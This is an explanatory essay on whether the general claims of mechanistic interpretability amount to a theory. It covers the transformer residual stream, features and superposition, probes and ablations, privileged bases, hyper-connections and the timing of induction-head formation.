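# Whether the general principles of mechanistic interpretability amount to a theory

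## What mechanistic interpretability studies and how a general claim can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the parts of trained neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Engineers choose the layout of the chain and the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but nobody writes them by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

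Mechanistic interpretability starts from a neural network's components and aims at a causal account of how they turn input into output, ideally one as explicit as a computer program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes three other kinds of interpretability, which do not explain the computation itself. Behavioural work compares inputs with outputs, attributional work measures how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and concept-based work searches a network's internal values for high-level concepts such as honesty. For some years mechanistic work produced mostly case studies. Since 2020 researchers have also drawn general claims from them, and it is an open question whether those claims amount to a theory of neural networks or to a set of working rules.

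### From tokens to predictions

Most of the general claims are about the transformer, the architecture of the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token.

The model first converts each token into a vector using an embedding table. The vector is a list of numbers, from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The model keeps a separate sum for each position in the text.

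The layers then alternate between two kinds. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into positive proportions that add up to one. It then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that these operations have two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information is added to the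 residual stream.

The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector in the residual stream, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors. The first matrix maps h to a larger number of neurons, typically about four times the dimension of the residual stream. The function σ is then applied to each neuron separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second matrix maps the result back to the dimension of the residual stream.

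After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. A transformer with no layers, which only embeds and unembeds, predicts the next token from the current token alone. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything a transformer does beyond that depends on its attention and MLP layers.

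### Features and circuits

The internal values of a layer at a given moment are a point in its activation space, which has one dimension per neuron or coordinate. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents in that space, for instance that an image contains a curve or that a text is in French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the neuron or direction that carries the property. They recommend the philosophers' distinction between the content of a representation (here, the property) and its vehicle (the neuron or direction). If "feature" refers only to the content, it is easier to distinguish which properties a network represents from how it represents them internally.

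A precise definition of "feature" has proved hard to find. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network had found but no chemist yet understood. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote the paper with this definition in mind, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

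A circuit is a part of a network's computation, made up of some features or components and the connections through which they influence one another. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a neuron that responds to cars takes its input from window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part. The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties, make circuits hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five properties, the single connection between them stands for twenty-five possible relations.

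A common tool for this problem is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. They hope that each of these units, called latents, responds to one property, but a latent may not correspond to a feature of the network.

### What probes, ablations and interventions can show

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that researchers can record every neuron in these networks at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Neuroscientists don't have this kind of access to brains. The difficulty is working out what the results imply.

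A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. When it succeeds, the information is present in a form that this kind of classifier can extract, but the network may not use it. A probe can also miss information that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear probe explains half the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. A decoder that first sets negative values of h to zero explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 89 percent for p = 0.1 and approaches 100 percent as p shrinks.

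In an ablation, researchers remove or zero a component to see what the model loses. If an ability disappears, the component contributed to it, at least on the inputs tested. If nothing changes, the component may have been idle, or other components may have compensated for its loss, which researchers call the hydra effect. Ablation is one kind of intervention, in which experimenters alter internal values while the network runs. They can also patch in a value recorded on a different input, or steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations. A successful intervention is evidence of causal influence, which a probe alone cannot supply, but it does not establish that the experimenters have found the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction in the residual stream can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but other,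 unidentified structures may also govern refusal.

Good case studies therefore combine methods. For example, to study the curve detectors of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues optimised images to excite these neurons and obtained curves. They collected the photographs that excited the neurons most, tested the neurons on synthetic curves, and rotated images until the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons, such as circle detectors, used the curve detectors in the expected way. They also set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still allowed that some rare second kind of stimulus might also activate the neurons.

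Shi and colleagues arrange claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest requires that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. The next four require, in order, that the feature's value can be read to a stated accuracy, that its direction is identified, that a reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing the model's behaviour, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route. The highest requires that the account correctly predicts the outcome of interventions not used to devise it. Not every level presupposes the one below. For instance, one can read feature values accurately while the data leave open which set of directions produced them.

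### From case studies to general claims

Early work of this kind examined neurons one at a time. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected recurrent networks, an older type of language model, by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019, others used probes to catalogue many of the things that activations contain.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called all three claims speculative and their evidence for the last one, universality, anecdotal.

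The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models, but only to severely simplified transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They found induction heads, which developed only in models with at least two attention layers. The toy models of 2022 were even smaller networks, trained on artificial data to represent many features in few dimensions, and their creators warned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues returned to language models in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applying sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently took the same approach.

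Five general claims came out of this work:

- The layers of a transformer communicate through a shared residual stream.
- Networks represent features as directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis).
- Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, by means of directions that are not all at right angles (superposition).
- Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, form abruptly during training and drive in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions from material in its input without any change to its weights.
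- When researchers enlarge the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, several more specific latents take the place of one (feature splitting).

### Identities, predictions and rules of thumb

An architectural identity is a true statement about a network that follows from how engineers built it, whatever the network has learned. For example, the original description of attention stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that the output is exactly the sum of separate contributions from each head. This equality would also hold in an untrained transformer with random weights.

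Trying a claim on random weights is usually a convenient way to check whether it is an identity, which holds for any weights, or an empirical claim about trained models. For example, it is an empirical claim that some attention heads in a trained model copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, because someone had to train models and look. Identities can be very useful, since rewriting an expression can reveal structure that the usual notation hides, but no experiment on a trained network can count for or against them. A single slogan may contain both an identity and an empirical claim, in which case the evidence bears only on the empirical claim.

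One test of a claim's empirical part is whether it makes risky predictions, meaning predictions that could fail and that rival views give reason to doubt. *Zoom In* gives an example from biology. Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, held in 1839 that new cells form somewhat as crystals do, while the rival view was that cells arise from other cells. Schwann turned out to be wrong, but his claim was properly scientific because microscopes could decide between the two views. Olah and colleagues wanted circuits to meet the same standard. They thought anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. A claim about neural networks in general is harder to specify, because its proponents must also say which networks it covers and what would count as an exception. They need a rival view to test it against, too. For example, superposition implies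 polysemantic neurons, but so do perpendicular feature directions that do not line up with the neurons, so finding polysemantic neurons does not by itself favour superposition.

A general claim can also be justified by unification, which means explaining different findings with fewer assumptions. Newton's law of gravitation covers falling stones, the orbit of the Moon and the tides, which earlier accounts had treated separately. A claim that needs an extra assumption for each new finding does not unify them, even if it gives them a common name. Superposition is a natural candidate for this test because researchers have invoked it to explain polysemantic neurons, the regular improvement of networks with size, and their vulnerability to tiny adversarial changes in the input.

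Finally, a general claim may be a heuristic, a rule that guides research usefully without being asserted as a general truth. For example, chemistry students learn that atoms tend to form bonds until they have eight electrons in their outer shell. The boron atom in boron trifluoride has only six on the usual count, but chemists still use the rule because they never took it for a law. Such an exception would be a serious problem for a claim meant to hold everywhere. In mechanistic interpretability, it is often unclear whether a claim is meant as a heuristic or as a general truth. Olah and colleagues presented their three claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on useful ways to understand them. A counterexample could refute an empirical statement while leaving the advice just as useful. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense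 composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, although they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models pointed towards the first.

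## The residual stream as a communication channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Part of this description follows directly from the architecture, and part is an empirical claim about how trained models use the stream.

### Four paths through two layers

Let x₀ be the embedded tokens, with one vector per position. Layer 1 computes some function F₁ of x₀ and adds the result, so x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀). Layer 2 does the same with x₁, so x₂ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁). After any number of layers, the stream is the embedding plus the sum of all layer outputs, even if the weights are random. This sum does not by itself separate the layers' effects on the prediction, because layer 2's input, x₁, already contains layer 1's output.

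For a transformer with attention layers only, one can go further. Suppose each layer has a single head, and leave normalisation aside for now. Write A₁ for the attention pattern of head 1 (the proportions in which it averages positions), OV₁ for the product of its output and value matrices, and H₁ for the whole operation. If one fixes the attention patterns at the values they take on a particular text, H₁ is linear, which means that its result for a sum is the sum of its results for the parts. Then x₁ = x₀ + H₁x₀, and

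x₂ = x₁ + H₂x₁ = x₀ + H₁x₀ + H₂x₀ + H₂H₁x₀.

Multiplying x₂ by the unembedding matrix U gives the scores for the next token. Since x₀ comes from the embedding matrix E, the scores are a sum of four terms, one for each path from the input tokens to the output:

| Path | Source of the information | Matrix from tokens to scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The current token | U·E |
| Through head 1 only | Positions weighted by A₁ | U·OV₁·E |
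| Through head 2 only | Positions weighted by A₂ | U·OV₂·E |
| Through head 1, then head 2 | Positions weighted by A₂A₁ | U·OV₂·OV₁·E |

The path through both heads acts like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head carries information from two tokens back. With twelve heads per layer, a typical number in their models, the expansion has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. These terms follow from the algebra, which does not determine their size. When the researchers removed all the virtual heads from a trained two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse. They speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

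### QK circuits, OV circuits and virtual weights

The product U·OV₁·E, the OV circuit of head 1, is a token-by-token table. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next token. The QK circuit determines where the head attends. If d is the vector at the current position and s the vector at an earlier one, the attention score is dᵀ·QK·s, where QK is the product of the transposed query matrix and the key matrix. In the first layer, d and s are token embeddings, so the QK circuit Eᵀ·QK₁·E is also a token-by-token table. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

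In the second layer, d and s also contain what head 1 added at their positions. Writing d = d₀ + d₁ and s = s₀ + s₁, with the contributions of head 1 as d₁ and s₁, the score again has four terms:

d₀ᵀ·QK₂·s₀ + d₁ᵀ·QK₂·s₀ + d₀ᵀ·QK₂·s₁ + d₁ᵀ·QK₂·s₁.

Head 1 can therefore influence where head 2 attends, either through head 2's query (Q-composition) or through its key (K-composition), which induction heads rely on. The path through both heads in the table above is V-composition, in which head 1 influences what head 2 moves.

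Because the two circuits are separate, the current token in a one-layer model affects how strongly a head attends to an earlier token, but what the head then writes depends only on the earlier token. If a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and so promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One can check for such errors in trained models, and Elhage and colleagues frequently found them. The architecture imposes this limitation on a single head, but a model could have avoided the errors by giving the two phrases to different heads.

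Any two layers, however far apart, have an implicit direct connection. If an earlier layer writes through a matrix W_out and a later layer reads through W_in, the entries of the product W_in·W_out, called virtual weights, describe how the later layer's input depends on the earlier layer's internal values. For two neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of the direction the earlier neuron writes and the direction the later one reads. A large virtual weight does not prove that the neurons interact in practice, because the earlier neuron may be inactive whenever the later one matters.

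### Where the algebra stops

The expansion treats attention patterns as fixed. In a running model, removing head 1 also changes A₂, so ablating head 1 does more than remove its two terms in the table. MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are a bigger obstacle. A neuron's input is still a sum of contributions from earlier components, but the neuron applies the nonlinear function σ to the total, so its output does not split into matching parts.

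A further qualification is that most transformers normalise the stream each time a layer reads it, to keep the numbers in a range suitable for training. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues show that one can absorb every step except the division into the neighbouring weights. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so every contribution to the stream affects how strongly the next layer reads all the others.

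For example, suppose the stream consists of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so the total has length 5. If the next layer divides by the total length, it reads the shorter contribution at strength 3/5. If an experimenter removes the longer contribution, the total length falls to 3 and the layer reads the shorter one at strength 1, although that contribution has not changed. The stream is an exact sum of its contributions, but later layers read that sum scaled by a factor that varies with the text. If an architecture normalised the stream itself after every addition, the stream would no longer be an exact sum either.

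### Narrow channels between heads

Elhage and colleagues suggested that because the stream has so many dimensions, layers can send different information to different layers by using different subspaces (smaller spaces within the stream, such as a line or a plane). An attention head's size limits it to a small subspace. Each head in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, passes everything through 64 numbers, so it can write to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, out of the stream's 768. Whether heads that work together share a small subspace doesn't follow from their size and has to be tested.

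To measure this, the 2021 framework introduced a composition score, ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖). Here W₁ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, W₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a two-layer model, the induction heads at first seemed to read from a single earlier head. The researchers later found a bug in their software, and the corrected scores showed more composition. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

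In larger models, the score is noisy. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified heads that work together on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A "mover" head copies a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads reduce its attention to the name that has occurred twice. Pairs of these heads did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The researchers then split each head's matrix into 64 components by singular value decomposition, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. One component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average of the others. Two components of a head that detects repeated tokens also stood out in that head's connection to the inhibition heads.

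Interventions supported the finding. Deleting the top-scoring component of a single inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent. Replacing an inhibition head's output with a vector along this one direction could switch the mover head's attention between the first and second names, whatever the names were, so the signal encodes a position in the list. Merullo and colleagues also copied the values in these channels from one sentence into a slightly different one. This removed 97.5 percent of the model's margin in favour of the right name, but the model chose the other name in only 35 percent of cases.

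These results could easily have come out differently, since the heads could have spread their signals over all 64 components. They did for K-composition, where Merullo and colleagues found no channel of one or two dimensions between a previous-token head and an induction head, the link that mattered most in the two-layer model. They also used small models and chose heads already known to interact. Narrow channels therefore exist, but it is doubtful that model components usually communicate through them.

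### Scarce bandwidth and deletion

The argument that the residual stream is crowded starts from the number of neurons, which does not by itself show that space is scarce. If each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first half of a 50-layer model has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the second half has as many again. This ratio follows from the model's design. There may still be plenty of room if few neurons are active at once or if many carry the same information. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses.

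Merullo and colleagues found crowding in one channel. Their prompts listed between 3 and 20 objects, then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. The researchers varied the values of three inhibition components and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these values, but at around nine or ten objects the regions became small and began to break up. Choosing values in the region of the right answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent with three objects. With eight objects, the same intervention brought accuracy to about 51 percent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four.

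This explains a failure that would otherwise look arbitrary. However, the crowded channel took up only three of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the result does not imply that the whole stream is full. The gain with only three objects also suggests that the model often fails to put the right value into the channel even when it has enough room.

If space in the residual stream is scarce, some components might free it up by deleting information. A neuron that reads a direction and writes the opposite one reduces what the stream contains along that direction. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of part of what they read. They called these findings hints of memory management and noted that the components may delete information only under certain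 conditions. To show that deletion frees up space, researchers would have to find a later component that writes new information in the cleared direction. Otherwise, the neuron may just be correcting an earlier contribution.

### Whether any coordinate is special

The stream's coordinates provide the best test of what the algebra implies for trained models. If the stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is adjusted to match, the model computes the same function. The individual coordinates therefore seem arbitrary, and one would expect them to look like any other direction, meaning that the stream should have no privileged basis. Yet the researcher Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

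Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They also introduced a more general measure, the kurtosis of the coordinates (the average fourth power of their deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance). If features lie in random directions, the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, but a random rotation of the same activations brought them to almost exactly 3.

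To find the cause, the researchers replaced layer normalisation, which treats coordinates individually, with a version that works the same way in any rotated set of coordinates. The outliers remained. The researchers also considered the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour storing large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model's weights hardly changed its loss, the measure of its prediction error.

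They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, all layers shared one rotation, so they computed in the same coordinates as each other but different ones from the stream. The outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates and not in the stream's. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, so transformers do not need special coordinates.

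This left Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights, as the main suspected cause. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest on the current batch of examples. Adam also divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. On its first step, a gradient of (3, 4) gives a step proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction. If one rotates the coordinates so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), which is parallel to the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike SGD's. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by eliminating the alternatives.

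Caples and Neuhaus pursued the hypothesis in a follow-up on the forum LessWrong. In a comment, Caples explained that models trained with SGD lack special coordinates because a feature could take many directions, random initial weights are very unlikely to align it with an axis, and SGD does not favour the axes. SGD would not remove an existing alignment either, so he guessed that special coordinates would persist if a model were trained with Adam and then SGD. He did not explain how Adam's separate statistics for each coordinate produce the alignment.

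A newer optimiser, Muon, makes another test possible. It adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and, in its basic form, gives the same result however the coordinates are rotated. If Adam causes special coordinates, they should be weaker in models trained with Muon. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 language models with Muon. These models would not isolate Adam's effect, however, because DeepSeek kept a variant of Adam for the embedding, the output matrix and the normalisation weights, all of which interact directly with the stream.

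The outliers are consistent with the algebra, which the rotation experiments confirmed. Rotation leaves the model's function unchanged, so many sets of weights are equally good, and the architecture does not determine which of them training will reach. The mistake was to also assume that training treats all directions alike. The algebra was still useful, because without it there would have been no reason to find the outliers surprising.

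### Several streams instead of one

The single running sum is a design choice, and some recent models depart from it. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the stream with n parallel streams. If X is the table of all n streams at one position, a layer updates it to

X′ = BX + C·F(AX).

Here A combines the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output F(AX) among them, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model learns all three, and they vary with the text.

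Much of the algebra carries over. A later layer still reads an earlier layer's output, but multiplied by a number, which is the later layer's A times all the B matrices in between times the earlier layer's C. The virtual weights are therefore the old product W_in·W_out times this number. Because the number varies with the text, one has to hold it fixed in the path expansion, just like the attention patterns.

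However, information no longer persists by default, since repeated multiplication by B can amplify it or make it fade. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured this at DeepSeek in a model with 27 billion parameters. The combined mixing matrices amplified signals up to about 3,000-fold, and the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to one. The largest amplification then fell to about 1.6. It would be 1 if the procedure that enforces the constraint were exact, but they stop it after 20 rounds to save time.

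With this constraint, mixing leaves the average of the streams unchanged apart from the small error, so the average is still a running sum of layer outputs, each multiplied by a factor. But differences between the streams can disappear even if no layer deletes them. If two streams hold the values 1 and 0 and B mixes them equally, both end up with 0.5, and the information about which one held the 1 is lost.

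Hyper-connections also bear on whether bandwidth is scarce, because they widen the stream without widening the layers. With four streams, mHC lowered the final loss of the 27-billion-parameter model by 0.021 and raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0 to 63.4 percent. We would expect this if the ordinary stream were too narrow, but the extra width came with flexible, text-dependent connections between layers. In a smaller comparison by Xie and colleagues, learning the mixing matrix B accounted for 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027. The version without any learned connections does not test width alone, because if its four streams start as copies of one another, they remain identical and add no room.

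By 2026, the design had moved beyond experiments and into both of DeepSeek's V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *mHC-lite* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the 20 rounds, and *mHC-SSM* (2026) applies the method to state-space models, which carry information along the text in a continually updated internal state. Anyone who trains a probe or a sparse autoencoder on a model with several streams has to decide whether to use the streams separately, their average, or the combination that a particular layer reads. The average would miss a property that the model encodes only in the differences between streams, even if later layers use that property.

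## Induction heads and the prediction of when they form

Induction heads are the best-known case of attention heads in different layers working together through the residual stream. Part of the general claim about them is that they form abruptly and early in training. Researchers have since tried to calculate in advance when this will happen.

### The circuit on one sequence

Suppose a text mentions someone called Quill Marsh, and each name is a single token. "Quill" (A) is at position 5 and "Marsh" (B) at position 6. At position 40, "Quill" appears again. A model with two attention layers can predict "Marsh" in four steps:

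1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5 and adds information about "Quill" to the residual stream. The stream at position 6 now contains both the token there and the token before it.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 40 computes a query from the current token, "Quill".
3. The head compares the query with a key from each position. It computes the keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so each key represents the token before its position. The key at position 6 represents "Quill" and gets the highest score.
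4. The head attends to position 6, where its value comes from the token itself. Its OV circuit raises the score of "Marsh" as the next token.

Step 3 is K-composition, the term d₀ᵀ·QK₂·s₁ in the second layer's attention score. The head compares tokens with one another and doesn't need a stored list of pairs, so it works even if "Quill Marsh" never occurred in the training data.

A model with one attention layer cannot do this at practical sizes. Its key at position 6 contains "Marsh" but nothing about the token before it, so "Quill" would have to attend strongly to "Marsh" wherever that name appeared. The head could find the earlier "Quill" at position 5, but it would then copy "Quill". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mentions a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that a single layer can do the task if its dimension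 grows exponentially. The need for two layers at practical sizes therefore follows from the architecture.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of one in GPT-2. In this circuit, an earlier head at position 40 attends to the first "Quill" and copies its position, 5. The later head adds one to this number and attends to position 6. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer in which several induction circuits compete during training, and the initial weights influence which one wins.

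### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do, because the weights of models with MLPs are hard to analyse. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Using random tokens rules out the possibility that a head attends to a word merely because it would fit well as the next one, as might happen in ordinary text.

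The study covered 34 transformers. Most had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, the researchers subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

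Induction heads formed during the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The evidence that the changes were abrupt is stronger for the small models, because the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each. They had only 14 or 15 of each larger model, most taken at twice the step count of the previous one.

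A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same final score, about 0.4. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover. Models with the same score can therefore differ in their ability to learn from context.

There is evidence against the possibility that an unusual stretch of text triggered all the changes at once. All the models except a set of small ones trained only on books saw much the same data in the same order, but the book-trained models went through the same change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, the training samples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing even when 95 percent of the samples in the critical window were masked.

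Olsson and colleagues also ablated single heads more than 50,000 times, at many points in training. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning by their measure came from induction heads. They considered the evidence for small models with MLPs only suggestive and did no ablations on the largest models, so the ablations do not show how far the result extends.

### Moving the change by altering the keys

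Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model now depends on it. As Barez and colleagues point out, that does not show that the ability developed because the head formed. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to build. They replaced the key at position j with a mixture

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If s is close to 0, every position presents the key of the token before it. In the example, position 6 then has the key of "Quill" without any help from an earlier layer, and a single head can do the whole job.

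If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with these "smeared" keys should go through the abrupt change, and deeper models might do so earlier. If the heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

This prediction was risky because someone who thought one-layer models were too shallow for in-context learning would have expected the altered model to fail as well. But the alteration would also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token, so it does not completely single out induction heads. Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers, and predicted the direction of the shift but not its size.

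### A formula for the number of updates

Aoyama and colleagues wanted to calculate the moment of formation from the training settings alone. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (the number of text chunks per weight update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per chunk). They also included six models from the public Pythia series, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted the best prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the moment of formation. A regression on the logarithms gave

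U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where U is the number of updates until induction heads begin to form.

For example, take B = 128 and C = 1,024. The numerator is about 574,000, B^0.37 is about 6.0 and C^0.62 is about 73.5, so U is about 1,300. Each update covers 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 tokens, so the total is about 170 million tokens.

According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. Doubling the context size makes them form after 35 percent fewer updates but 30 percent more tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore specific to one training set-up and is not a constant of transformers.

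Model size had no significant effect. Its estimated exponent was −0.003 (95 percent confidence interval −0.130 to 0.125). At the ends of this interval, a model ten times as large would need about a quarter fewer updates or a third more. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate effect, though even that would be surprisingly small for models that differ in size by a factor of 100.

### How well the formula predicts

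The formula's token counts correlate with the observed ones at r = .986. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the exponents from the same 35 models, so the correlation measures fit. Part of the agreement also arises because both token counts are update counts multiplied by the same known product B·C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million.

Cross-validation came closer to prediction. Five times, the formula was fitted to 28 of the models and used to calculate the number of updates for the other seven. It explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance. That is a good result, but the held-out models mostly came from the same experiments as the models used for fitting, with the same text and learning-rate schedule. The six Pythia models all used a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so they are informative about model size but provide only one data point for batch and context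 size.

Repeated runs suggest that the formula is somewhat inaccurate even within the range it was fitted to. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their configurations with three random seeds each. With B = 128 and C = 1,024, induction heads formed after about 970 updates on average (reading their logarithms as base 10), so the formula's 1,300 is a third too high. With B = 512, the average was about 810. Quadrupling the batch size thus reduced the number of updates by 16 percent, while the formula implies 40 percent. Aoyama and colleagues noticed that the timing hardly changes beyond a batch size of 128 and suspected that still larger batches no longer improve the individual updates much. A single power of B cannot describe this levelling off. They also found signs that induction heads form later again at very long context sizes.

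The models of Olsson and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula outside the range used to fit it. They had a context size of 8,192 tokens and used about a million tokens per update, so their batch size was about 128. For these values, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 360 updates, or 0.37 billion tokens. This is much too early, since Olsson and colleagues saw the change begin at around 2.5 billion tokens, and even the window that Aoyama and colleagues attribute to them is one to three billion. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the longest context in the fit was 2,048 tokens, and because the learning rate in the small models was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which probably delayed everything.

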